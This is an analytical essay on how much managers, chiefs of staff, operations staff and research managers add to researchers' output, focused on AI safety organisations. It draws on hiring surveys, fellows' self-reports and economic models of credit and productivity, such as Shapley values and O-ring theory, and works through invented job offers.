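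How much a manager adds also depends on how the work is structured. In the experiment, a team scored only as well as its weakest part, which rewards a manager who notices problems and moves people to fix them. Some research is similar, since a large experiment can fail because one instrument is late, and a paper has to wait for its last analysis. But when a group tries ten ideas and its reputation rests on the best one, rescuing the worst project adds almost nothing. A manager would add more by helping the group choose better ideas or by giving the strongest project more time, and the experiment didn't measure either.

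Hospitals are a useful intermediate case because their managers also oversee highly trained experts. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Otero and Muñoz (2022) studied a reform in Chile that led younger people who had studied management to replace older doctors who had not as chief executives of public hospitals. Hospital mortality fell by about 8%, and the improvement came from hospitals where the new chief executive had managerial qualifications. These executives made operating rooms more efficient and reduced staff turnover. This kind of support can therefore improve experts' results even when it comes from someone with less medical experience. However, Fenizia cites work by Janke and colleagues, who found that the chief executives of large public hospitals in the UK made no difference to performance.

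Fenizia also cites a study of India's public research and development laboratories by Choudhury and colleagues. They found that research productivity rose when the chief executive and middle managers were better aligned. This finding and the link in Shibayama's survey between junior members' part in planning and citations both concern how leaders and staff divide or coordinate the work. Neither finding measures the effect of replacing an average research manager with a better one.

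## Enabling roles in AI safety organisations

AI safety organisations try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI through technical research or by influencing policy. Many are small and growing fast, and some of their leaders find managers and operations staff harder to hire than researchers. The fullest case for taking management and operations jobs is *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Nobody appears to have measured managers' effects in this field as economists have in government offices and service companies, so the case relies on surveys, interviews and first-hand accounts.

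### What the jobs change in a researcher's week

A research manager helps researchers set goals, keep to them and get past obstacles. Many work for fellowships, where newcomers spend a few months on a project under an experienced mentor. Daniel Filan enjoyed talking to researchers during a PhD in AI but did not want a research career, and became a research manager at MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London. Filan mostly talks with fellows and mentors about how projects are going and what each side needs to tell the other. Jeffrey Heninger, a former plasma physicist in the same job, finds that some fellows want to discuss the details of their research, while others need help with scheduling or someone to talk to about the strain of the programme.

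ERA, which ran a fellowship in Cambridge on risks to humanity's survival, estimated how much time a manager spent on each fellow in 2023. Each fellow had about an hour of meetings a week, which took the manager half an hour to prepare. Comments on drafts, discussions of ideas and careers, casual chats and messages took up to three more hours per fellow. A manager with six fellows would spend between 9 and 27 hours a week on them. *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job advert from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes a post in which one manager is responsible for about 15 fellows in each cohort. At ERA's rates that would take between 22.5 and 67.5 hours a week, so most of those fellows probably get an amount of support near the lower end of ERA's range.

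A programme manager runs a fellowship or a series of workshops or events. MATS's *Program Manager*, an advert for a post in London, describes running a programme for about 80 fellows every six months and acting as the link between them, the research managers and the operations staff. This can save fellows the time they would spend finding out whom to ask about, say, a computing budget. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people want the job.

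A chief of staff helps one leader get more done. One told 80,000 Hours that they had run an important hiring round and drafted public communications for a chief executive, who could then concentrate on more urgent strategic questions. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a set of job adverts from the largest funder of AI safety work, describes a typical day. The chief of staff spends one to three hours meeting with the leader, recommending what to delegate and what to follow up, and much of the rest of the day on their own projects. In the funder's technical AI safety team, where six people gave out about $150 million a year, those projects might include launching a call for research proposals or finding ways to attract senior researchers. Such a chief of staff could affect the work of many researchers, most of whom they never meet.

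An operations lead manages contracts, pay, hiring processes and internal systems. Senior roles involve more strategy, and one expert compared a chief operating officer to a strategy consultant who stays to carry out the advice. In a small team, the same person may also organise events. Researchers benefit when, for example, someone can look up an answer in a staff handbook instead of interrupting their own work and a colleague's to ask.

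Recruiters save researchers time on reading applications and interviewing, but their influence on who the researchers work with probably matters more. In an August 2026 advert for its headhunting team, 80,000 Hours says roughly half of the people hired in its searches were never in its database. A recruiter who searched only that database would have missed them.

### Surveys of hiring needs

According to the 2026 review, two surveys found senior management and operations posts the hardest to fill. One is presumably the survey behind 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), and the other came from a grantmaker the review does not name. Two organisations that train people for the field also asked employers what they need. MATS interviewed employers in late 2025, and the course provider BlueDot Impact reported the answers it received in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

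| Survey | Participants | Topics | Hardest to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 38 leaders of AI safety organisations | Future hiring, how to build skills, scarce qualities in applicants | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know the field |
| Unnamed grantmaker | Not stated | Hiring difficulties | Senior managers and operations leaders |
| MATS | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Hiring needs, constraints and skills gaps | Senior people who can supervise others |
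| BlueDot | More than 10 hiring managers | Hiring needs | People who can lead work independently |

The published results only partly support the review's claim. The 2025 summary puts chiefs of staff first but omits chief operating officers and directors of operations, and the other three profiles have little to do with management. The summary also leaves out how many of the 38 leaders gave each answer. The review may draw on answers that 80,000 Hours has not published, but outsiders cannot check those answers or the grantmaker's survey.

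MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions from the interviews, not a quantitative study. The report sorts people by what they contribute. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, and Connectors create new agendas or entirely new approaches. Amplifiers help others do research, manage projects across organisations or turn technical findings into action. Most enabling roles fit the Amplifier category.

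Demand for Amplifiers is growing, according to the interviews, but technical organisations currently want Iterators most. Their main constraint is that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Even organisations with money to spend therefore turn down promising juniors and hire people who need little guidance. A research manager could take over the parts of supervision that don't require technical expertise, such as tracking progress and settling disagreements. That would help less if juniors mainly lack a senior researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running.

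### The multiplier argument

80,000 Hours argues that a good operator multiplies the output of a whole team. Operators can free up leaders' time, which is extremely valuable, and their decisions about pay or hiring affect everyone the organisation employs. Talented people sometimes achieve little because they work somewhere badly organised. The need for operators is becoming more pressing as the field grows, since donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years and someone has to turn that money into working teams. One nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to 80 within a year.

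A companion review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, applies the argument to people who recruit and train researchers. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. Suppose the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field. The number who would not have joined without BlueDot is then

1,000 × (1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 91

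or about 13 for each of its seven staff. The review concludes that each of them has probably contributed more than they would have in a role without this multiplier effect.

The 10% is an assumption, so the calculation shows only how large the effect could be. It also counts all careers equally, though their value differs greatly if research output is as skewed in this field as in most others. Thirteen additional researchers might together produce less than one exceptional researcher, or one of them might be exceptional. The review does offer some direct evidence that such programmes influence people. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project among the most important factors in their choice of path. But the survey question does not show how many of them would have entered the field without that project.

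### Why scarcity is weak evidence of impact

A post can be hard to fill for reasons unrelated to its effect on research, such as low pay, little prestige or the need for an unusual combination of skills. All three seem to apply to enabling roles in AI safety. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that research often brings more acclaim than operations and that experienced managers can often earn more elsewhere. Training programmes also favour research. The fieldbuilding review cites an estimate that fellowships would train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other work.

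Employers get plenty of applicants but few whom they consider suitable. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of published material, Zurek (2026) reports anecdotal evidence that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's expectations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified ones for the job of helping to run it.

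An employer that leaves a post empty instead of hiring the best available applicant must believe that a poor hire would do harm or that someone much better will turn up. This is some evidence that employers see large differences between candidates. It also matters for a suitable candidate's marginal contribution, because the post may otherwise stay empty for months. But it does not show how much filling the post would improve the research.

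Most of the sources also have an interest in the answer, though they are the most likely to know it. 80,000 Hours recruits for the field, MATS was hiring research managers when it published its staff's accounts of the job, and Coefficient Giving funds MATS and was hiring chiefs of staff. More seriously, their reports are not independent of each other. Zurek warns that much of the published evidence on hiring comes from MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which calls research management a substantial bottleneck, starts from a conversation with Kidd, though it adds that other leaders say similar things.

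### What fellows say about their research managers

MATS has asked its fellows directly how much research management helps them. On average, they estimate that they get 18% more done because of it. Filan, writing for MATS, multiplies this by the six or so fellows each manager supports:

6 × 0.18 = 1.08

By this estimate, a research manager adds about as much as one more average fellow would. Filan thinks it is plausible but not obvious that the fellows' estimates are accurate.

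To estimate a manager's effect, fellows have to compare their output with what they would have produced without one, which they can't observe. An average can also depend heavily on a few people. If five fellows each reported a 2% gain and a sixth reported 98%, the average would be 18%, and the estimate of the manager's total contribution would depend almost entirely on whether the sixth was right. One of Heninger's former fellows claimed an improvement of more than 100%.

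In the summer of 2023, MATS offered a coaching service called Scholar Support, and 49 of 60 fellows used it at least once. Those who did spent an average of 3.4 hours in meetings. Fellows valued the support they received at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a minority must have valued it far more than the rest.

The average fellow also reported gaining 22 productive hours over the summer. In a ten-week programme of 40-hour weeks, that would be 5.5% of the working time, well below 18%. MATS later expanded the service to include research management, which could explain a larger effect. Better advice may also increase both the number of productive hours and what a fellow achieves in each one. However, people may simply give higher answers when asked for a percentage. Even 22 hours would be a good return on 3.4 hours of meetings, though the managers' preparation time would reduce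 that return.

ERA surveyed its 2023 fellows anonymously and found that they generally rated research management highly. The value of research management varied with how available the mentor was and how much the manager knew about the subject, and some fellows thought the managers were too junior. ERA notes that dissatisfied fellows may have been less likely to reply.

All of these answers come from fellows, most of them early in their careers. Senior researchers already know how to plan a project and whom to ask for advice, so a research manager may help them less. Similarly, the studies of star scientists' deaths found the largest losses among early-career coauthors. A star may gain more from someone who takes over hiring or administration, but the fellows' surveys do not cover that kind of help.

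### The search for a before-and-after measure

A change at MATS in 2024 came closest to a natural experiment. In the four-month extension after its main programme, MATS formalised research management for its London cohort and expanded the team there to two full-time staff. In that extension, 75% of fellows published results, whether as a paper, a forum post or code. Comparing this with the previous extension would not isolate the managers' effect, because the fellows were different, the cohort grew from 26 to 36, and the London team added weekly talks and a visit to Google DeepMind.

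A programme could better estimate the effect of research managers by assigning them to a randomly chosen half of its fellows, but one cohort would be too small. With 18 fellows in each half and about 75% of them publishing, chance alone would typically shift the difference in publication rates between the halves by 14 percentage points. Detecting an increase from 65% to 75% would take about 325 fellows in each half. Several large fellowships could together reach that number within a few years if they agreed on what to measure and were willing to leave half of their fellows without a research manager.

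Advocates of enabling roles can fairly reply that few jobs in the field could meet this standard. Teams are small, and 80,000 Hours notes that they often work on neglected problems with little feedback, so it can take years to learn whether the research was useful. Fieldbuilders get quick feedback by surveying participants and improving the next event, as the companion review points out, but this mostly shows what participants thought of the programme. The nearest measured effect in research is from *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2020), which found 11% more publications per scientist when new managers aligned with national reforms joined Indian public laboratories, but it did not measure the effect of a chief of staff or a fellowship's research manager.

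Direct reports of time saved are useful even without experiments. A chief executive knows whether they had to run a hiring round. If it would have taken 60 hours of their time but took 10 with a chief of staff in charge, the 50-hour saving is real and fairly easy to check. It is harder to know how much research benefited, because the executive might have spent those hours settling the organisation's strategy or in meetings of little value.

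A chief of staff at Coefficient Giving wrote that they had become much more optimistic about the difference each new hire could make, because the team was too stretched to pursue some opportunities that were painful to miss. This is first-hand evidence that the team had valuable work left undone. But the writer had joined only a few weeks earlier, and the comment, posted under a recruitment notice, encouraged readers to apply.

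### Why employers want knowledge of the field

Experienced managers are often surprised when an AI safety organisation rejects them early for a job that matches their background. The rejection is often vague, but according to a review by 80,000 Hours, many of these candidates have not shown enough "context", meaning knowledge of the field and the organisation's goals. The review says senior staff need context because they sometimes stand in for leaders and have to make the decisions those leaders would make. An organisation that expects AI to transform the world within a few years may budget very differently from an ordinary charity. Employers also want people who share the mission, and busy teams hesitate to spend time teaching newcomers. One expert would trade several years of a candidate's management experience for good strategic judgement about the field.

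Specialised work with clear limits, such as building personnel or IT systems, requires the least knowledge of the field. Zurek distinguishes "hard ops", such as finance and law, for which organisations can usually hire outsiders, from "soft ops", such as programme and talent management, which usually require familiarity with the field. Nearly everyone in a small organisation needs some context, while larger organisations have more posts that don't require it.

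Organisations can also contract out some of the work, as they commonly do with payroll and taxes. *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* argues that this has limits. Freelancers who notice a deep problem in an organisation often avoid raising it for fear of overstepping, while a full-time generalist has more reason to deal with it. Thorough vetting is also hard to justify for a short contract, so the organisation risks getting poor work. These limits are a reason to keep some generalists on staff even when a freelancer could do each of their tasks.

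Opinions differ on how much technical knowledge the other jobs require. MATS wants research managers with relevant research experience, and many of its current ones have advanced degrees in technical subjects. But Kidd told 80,000 Hours that project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well, and that it doesn't require being a great researcher. Holmes, who managed research at MATS before moving to the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks a broad view of current research matters more than deep technical knowledge. Coefficient Giving did not require technical experience even for the chief of staff of its technical AI safety team.

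These differences suggest that employers create part of the shortage. According to Zurek, organisations want senior staff who are experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment. There were also almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, according to the review. Some readers objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed people in similar roles for decades. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. If the readers are right, better recruiting could ease the shortage considerably, and a candidate from inside the field would be easier to replace than the surveys imply.

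Researchers could fill some enabling roles because they already have much of the context. Some fellowships offer research management contracts of about three months, long enough for a researcher to see how several teams work and whether managing suits them. Taking such a contract delays the researcher's own papers, which matters most to someone who has not yet published much.

### AI agents and support work

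AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can already take over some of an assistant's work, such as drafting routine messages, keeping notes and maintaining spreadsheets. They have been less successful at choosing people. Zurek reports that fellowship staff are usually sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except sometimes to reject the most obviously unsuitable applications. Applicants also use AI, which makes polished applications easier to produce and less informative.

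The best-documented changes are in technical work. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their processes had changed completely in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire software features. Senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice badly designed code, which junior engineers often accept uncritically and someone has to rewrite later. The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the Iterators' daily work.

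Suppose a researcher spends two weeks choosing a question, seven running experiments and one checking the results. If AI agents reduce the experiments to one week, a project takes four weeks instead of ten, and the researcher can complete 2.5 times as many in a year. Anyone who helps the researcher choose better questions now improves 2.5 times as many projects, while an assistant who takes over the experiments can save the researcher at most one week per project, down from seven.

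Managers could gain for the same reason, if they help with choosing and checking. 80,000 Hours expects growing demand for experienced managers who can oversee what AI produces and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. It argues in its fieldbuilding review that social and entrepreneurial skills are hard to automate and will probably become more valuable.

That prediction is less certain than the one about agenda-setters. Much of management is assigning tasks, tracking progress and reminding people of deadlines, and software can do a lot of this. Workplace Insight's *AI turns out to be an effective administrator for academics* (2024) describes a study by Maximilian Koehler and Henry Sauermann of research projects in which AI managed human workers. They concluded that AI could take over management functions, might do some of them better than people, and could let projects run on a larger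 scale. AI systems have improved greatly since then. The parts that Heninger and other research managers emphasise, such as noticing that a fellow is struggling but has not admitted it, may be harder to hand over to AI.

Automation could also mean that research needs less management. A researcher who works with AI agents instead of five junior colleagues has fewer people to hire, pay and keep on good terms with one another. Research managers at fellowships mostly support junior researchers, and employers expect to need less of the technical work that juniors do. The managers' jobs would then depend on fellowships training people for other work, such as setting research agendas or supervising AI systems.

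MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report on hiring needs had held up. Its impression was that the report's three types still describe the field well, but that employers now want Iterators with much better judgement about what to work on.

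## Calculating an enabling worker's share of a researcher's impact

Someone deciding whether to support a researcher may want to know what share of that researcher's impact would be theirs. The answer depends on what "share" means, and the fairest definition for dividing credit can lead to a bad choice of job.

### Three meanings of "share"

Suppose a star alone produces 6 units of research a year, a supporter alone produces none, and the two together produce 10.

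The supporter's marginal contribution is 10 − 6 = 4, because output would be 6 without them. The star's is 10 − 0 = 10. These add up to 14, although total output is only 10, because both contributions include the 4 units that require both people.

The Shapley division, which takes its name from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. It imagines the people arriving one at a time, records how much each arrival adds, and averages over every possible order:

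| Order of arrival | Added by the star | Added by the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Star first | 6 | 4 |
| Supporter first | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 |

The shares always add up to the total. People who contribute equally get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Only one way of dividing the total has these properties and also follows the rule that shares from separate projects add up (Sempere 2019, *Shapley values*).

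The third meaning is the gain over a replacement. If the star produces 10 units with the supporter and would have produced 9 with a replacement, the supporter's gain is 10 − 9 = 1 unit.

### Which meaning suits a career choice

A career choice should depend on how much more the candidate would contribute than a replacement, because that difference is how much the research changes if the candidate takes the job. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used two rescue missions to show that dividing the total benefit among contributors can lead people to make the wrong choice.

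In a hypothetical rescue, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth person joins, the ten others die and no more miners are saved, because the other four would have saved them all anyway. Yet dividing the credit equally among the five gives each person 20 lives, which makes joining seem better than saving ten.

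In the other mission, only four people are available, and all four must take part to save the 100. One of them could save 50 people elsewhere. If the four share the credit equally, that person gets credit for only 25 lives by joining, but leaving to save the 50 would let the 100 die.

A job is like the mission with a fifth rescuer if there is an excellent second candidate, and like the mission without one if nobody else can do it. The Shapley division accounts for replacements, but not in a way that helps a candidate choose. Sempere considers a post worth 100 units with three equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. The organisation gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two who are not hired, even though the successful applicant adds nothing over a replacement.

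Sempere argues for using Shapley values in decisions because marginal contributions can lead people to coordinate badly. Suppose twenty people can either work on a shared project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or each carry out a separate project worth 10. The separate projects are worth 200 in total, but all twenty people might join the shared one because each could claim a marginal contribution of 100. Their Shapley shares would be 5 each in the shared project and 10 each in the separate ones, which favours the separate projects.

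Whether joining is a mistake depends on what the others will do. If the other 19 will take part regardless, someone who leaves gives up 100 units to gain 10, so joining is right. If they would leave too, everyone should leave. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes this argument about a similar case and concludes that the apparent counterexamples disappear once people work out what would happen otherwise. The twenty people still need to talk, since each might wrongly assume the others have already decided.

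Parfit originally argued that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together, as well as the effects of their own acts. He withdrew that claim four years later in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988).

Most job-seekers join an organisation whose staff and plans are largely settled, so they can take both as given. The Shapley division is more useful to a donor who is comparing organisations. If a fellowship, a research manager and a recruiter all claim credit for the same paper, adding up their marginal contributions would count it several times.

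### Why support might be worth more to a star

Economists have proposed several reasons why the same help could add more to a talented person's output than to an average person's. Each depends on how the work is organised.

#### A leader's reach

Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, modelled organisations in which the talent of the person at the top affects everyone below. For a single team, the formula is

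*X* = *g*(*a*) × θ(*aT*/*Q*) × *Q*

Here *X* is the team's output, *a* is the leader's talent, *T* is the leader's time and *Q* is the combined skill of the team. The term *g*(*a*) represents decisions that help everyone at once, such as choosing a good research direction. The term θ(*aT*/*Q*) represents the leader's attention, which the members share. This second term rises with *T*, but each extra hour adds less than the one before.

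If θ is a square root, the formula becomes *X* = *g*(*a*) × √(*aTQ*), and an assistant who gives the leader 10% more time raises output by √1.1 − 1, or 4.9%. This percentage is the same for every leader, so the added output is worth more for a star than for an average researcher.

The conclusion fails if the star's talent does not improve other people's work, for example because the star works alone or has colleagues who pursue unrelated ideas. An assistant could still save the star's time, but only the star's own output would benefit.

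#### One weak task

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considered products that a single mistake can ruin. The theory takes its name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Leaving out capital, the formula is

*y* = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *y* is expected output, *n* is the number of tasks and *B* is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Each *q* is the average fraction of the product's value that remains after one worker performs a task.

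Suppose a project has four tasks, and a better support worker raises the *q* of one of them from 0.8 to 0.9. If the other three tasks each have a *q* of 0.95, the improvement adds 0.1 × 0.95³, or 8.6% of the project's full value. If they each have a *q* of 0.7, it adds only 3.4%. The same improvement in support therefore adds more value when the rest of the team does its work well.

Kremer's model implies that the best secretaries will work with the best lawyers. Secretaries at major law firms do earn more than those at local offices, though Kremer acknowledges other explanations, such as pressure for fair pay within a firm. When tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled people should do the last ones, because a late mistake wastes more work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure, but Rembrandt painted the face and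 hands himself.

The conclusion fails if several mediocre workers can replace one good one, or if one worker can correct another's mistakes. Suppose a star and an assistant both check an analysis, and it is sound if either of them does the job properly. The chance of success is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

A good assistant now adds less when the star is more reliable. Raising the assistant's *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1 percentage point if the star's *q* is 0.9, but 5 points if it is 0.5.

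Tasks may also differ in importance. Kremer suggests that an orchestra's output might depend more on the violinist than on the cellist. The second-best musician might then do more good as a violinist in the second-best orchestra than as a cellist in the best one. Someone choosing between research at an ordinary organisation and a supporting job with a star faces much the same choice.

#### Routine problems

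In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, helpers solve the common problems and pass the rest to an expert. If each helper meets one problem per period, the number of helpers one expert can serve is

*n* = 1 / [*c*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of problems the helpers solve themselves, and *c* is the time the expert spends on each question, as a fraction of the time a whole problem takes. If helpers solve 80% of problems and *c* is 0.25, one expert can serve 1 / (0.25 × 0.2) = 20 helpers. If the helpers learn to solve 90%, the expert can serve 40.

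If the expert can solve every problem, the team of 20 helpers solves 20 problems per period with the expert's help. Working separately, the helpers would solve 16 and the expert 1, for a total of 17. The advantage of teamwork disappears when *c* reaches 1, because the expert then takes as long to answer a question as to solve a problem from scratch.

The model also assumes that helpers know which problems they can't solve. This is less likely to be true in research, where a strange result may be either a routine error or a discovery. A helper who mistakes a discovery for an error and discards it saves the expert some time, but the lost discovery matters far more.

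*Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2009) applied these ideas to American law offices, where junior lawyers called associates work for partners. Garicano and Hubbard estimate that hiring a first associate extended a partner's skill by about 30% more in 1992 than in 1977, because working together had become easier. Computerised legal research may have contributed, but they could not tell from their data. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) estimates that organising work this way raises lawyers' productivity by at least 30%. Both estimates come from fitting a model to earnings and staffing, so they depend on its assumptions. Associates are also qualified lawyers, so the gain from adding an assistant to a research group could be much smaller.

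### The formula

For a supporter who mainly saves a researcher's time, the yearly gain is approximately

gain = *V* × *e* × (*h* − *r*)

- *V* is the value of the researcher's output in a year. An average researcher's output counts as 1.
- *e* is the percentage by which output rises when research time rises by 1%.
- *h* is the time the supporter frees, minus the time the researcher spends supervising them, as a percentage of the researcher's existing research time.
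- *r* is the same percentage for the replacement. If the job would otherwise stay empty, *r* is zero.

Suppose a star does research for 30 hours a week. An assistant does four hours of the star's other work but needs an hour of supervision, which saves the star three hours, so *h* is 10%. The next-best candidate would do 3.6 hours of that work but need 1.5 hours of supervision, which would save 2.1 hours, so *r* is 7%.

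The formula assumes that the researcher spends the freed time on research. It also leaves out other kinds of help, such as better advice. For a manager who improves the work directly, one can replace *e* × (*h* − *r*) with the percentage by which output exceeds what it would be under the replacement. The studies of managers come close to measuring this percentage, but mostly in routine work.

### Three job offers

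The following offers are invented and all assume that *e* is 1. The assistant would work for a star who produces ten times as much as an average researcher. For comparison, the top 10% of scientists in Frahm and Shepelyansky's data had about six times the average number of citations, and the top 1% had about 20 times.

| Offer | Calculation | Gain | Value without subtracting the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
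| Assistant to a star | 10 × 1 × (0.10 − 0.07) | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Manager of eight average researchers | 8 × 1 × 1 × (0.10 − 0.06) | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Own research | 1.2 − 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Subtracting what a replacement would produce reverses the ranking. The candidate's own research drops from first place because someone else in that post would produce 1.0 of the 1.2 units. The manager's job moves from last to first, but its lead is small and means little, since it would vanish if the replacement manager freed 6.25% of the researchers' time instead of 6%.

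MATS estimates that a research manager adds about as much as one more average fellow, assuming an 18% gain for each of six fellows. The same correction applies to this estimate. If another available manager would have achieved a 15% gain, hiring the better one adds 6 × 0.03 = 0.18 of a fellow.

#### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the assistant's gain depends on *e* and *r*, with *V* still at 10 and *h* at 10%.

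| Time the replacement would free (*r*) | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (job stays empty) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 9% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When *e* is 1, the assistantship has more impact than the candidate's own research only if the replacement would free less than 8% of the star's research time. When *e* is 0.5, the limit is 6%. A candidate who is only slightly better than the replacement therefore adds little, even to a star's work.

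A vacancy can raise the result considerably. If the star would need six months to find the replacement, *r* averages 3.5% in the first year and the gain for that year is 0.65. Over a three-year stay, the average gain rises from 0.30 to about 0.42 a year. Employers report that some enabling roles are hard to fill, but a candidate should ask how long the particular post is likely to stay open.

The formula also leaves out what the replacement does instead. If that person takes another post and adds 0.05 there, the total gain from the assistantship rises from 0.30 to 0.35. This correction applies to every offer, so it affects the ranking only if the displaced candidates have different prospects. For example, a skilled manager might find another useful job, while a junior researcher might leave the field.

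### The value of a star's time

The value of assisting a star depends on how much more an hour of the star's time is worth than an hour of the assistant's, and on how many hours of work it takes to free one of the star's. A common argument for becoming an assistant, which 80,000 Hours applies to chiefs of staff, is based on the star's time being worth far more, but omits the second factor.

In the example above, an assistant works perhaps 40 hours a week to free three hours of the star's time. If each of those three hours is worth ten hours of an average researcher's time, the assistant frees the equivalent of 30 average research hours a week, which is one average researcher's output and matches the 1.00 in the table. The star's higher productivity therefore makes up for the assistant working many more hours than the star gains. If another assistant would have freed 2.1 hours a week anyway,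 hiring this one adds only 0.9.

The amount of work a star can hand over is also limited. A star who works 50 hours a week and already spends 30 on research can delegate at most 20 hours, and fewer in practice, because some tasks, such as supervising students or speaking to a funder, need the star's own judgement or presence.

Supervising a chief of staff at first uses up much of the time they save the leader, although chiefs of staff aim to understand the leader's thinking well enough to eventually need little supervision, according to 80,000 Hours. A chief of staff who takes on four hours of the leader's work a week but needs three hours of guidance frees only one hour. If they later take on six hours and need one hour of guidance, they free five. A chief of staff who stays only briefly could therefore leave just as they start to save the leader much time.

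#### What an extra hour produces

*e* is harder to judge than the number of hours saved. If the star has a backlog of good ideas and lacks only time, *e* may be close to 1. It could be higher if the assistant clears whole days, since a difficult proof or experiment may need long uninterrupted periods. It will be lower if the star is waiting for equipment, data or other people's work, or if the extra time goes to less promising projects. In the square-root version of Rosen's model, *e* is about 0.5 because the team's skill also limits output.

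The type of work the assistant takes over also matters. Running a basic researcher's experiments for them could deprive them of a source of ideas, as Shibayama and colleagues' survey suggested, whereas booking their travel would not.

A candidate can roughly estimate both numbers by asking the star to record a typical week, noting which tasks someone else could do and what the star would have done with the time. What the star actually did the last two or three times they gained a free day would be better evidence than a prediction, because people easily overestimate how much of their spare time they would spend on research.

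### Uncertainty about who is a star

The calculations so far assume that the candidate knows the researcher is a star. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the researcher will produce 10 units a year and a 70% chance that they will produce 1. The expected value of their output is

*V* = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

and the expected gain from the assistantship falls to 3.7 × 0.03 = 0.11. This is little more than half the gain from the candidate's own research.

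If *p* is now the probability that the researcher is a star, the assistantship is better than the candidate's own research when

(1 + 9*p*) × 0.03 > 0.20

which requires *p* to be above about 0.63. Under these assumptions, the assistantship never beats managing eight average researchers, because even a certain star gives a gain of only 0.30.

#### How strong the evidence has to be

A probability of 0.63 is high for someone at the start of a career. Suppose that one researcher in 20 becomes a star, and that 60% of future stars win a certain early prize, compared with 7% of everyone else. Among 1,000 researchers, 30 of the 50 future stars and about 67 of the other 950 would win it, so only about 31% of the winners would become stars.

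The figure would reach 63% only if the prize were about 32 times as common among future stars as among other researchers. If 60% of future stars still won it, fewer than 2% of other researchers could win it. Several independent signs might together be this informative, but a prize, a famous supervisor and a post at a leading laboratory are not independent, because each helps a researcher get the others.

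Studies of star scientists offer limited help with this. *Superstar Extinction* counted winners of certain early-career awards as stars, so it does not show how often such people go on to do exceptional work. A long record of influential papers is better evidence, but by the time a researcher has one, other good assistants also want the job, and *r* is likely to be higher.

#### Little-known researchers and empty posts

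This creates a trade-off between how certain a researcher's talent is and how easily they could find another assistant. Suppose the researcher with a 30% chance of being a star would otherwise have no assistant. Then *r* is zero and the expected gain is 3.7 × 0.10 = 0.37, which is more than the 0.30 from helping an established star who has a good second candidate. However, the post may be empty because the researcher has little work to hand over or is difficult to work with, and either would lower *h*.

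#### Changing jobs later

A candidate can also take the assistantship for a trial period. Suppose the researcher's true ability becomes clear after one year, and an assistant who finds that the researcher is average can still move into their own research. With the original figures and a 30% chance that the researcher is a star, the expected gain over four years is

0.3 × (4 × 0.30) + 0.7 × (0.03 + 3 × 0.20) = 0.80

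This equals four years of the candidate's own research at 0.20 a year. If it takes two years to find out, the total falls to 0.68. One year is optimistic if the main evidence is citations, but an assistant sees drafts, failed projects and colleagues' reactions long before outsiders do.

#### The candidate's own talent

The candidate may also turn out to be a star. Suppose they have a 3% chance of producing 10 units a year and otherwise produce 1.2, while the replacement in the research post has a 1% chance of producing 10 and otherwise produces 1.0. The expected outputs are

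0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 1.2 = 1.46

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.09

and the gain from doing research rises from 0.20 to about 0.37. That is more than either of the original enabling roles offers, even though the candidate is very unlikely to become a star. An estimate that allows for exceptional success by the researcher but not by the candidate is therefore biased towards support. Few people can tell a 3% chance from a 1% chance in their own case, so a period of independent research may be worth more for what it reveals than for the papers it produces.
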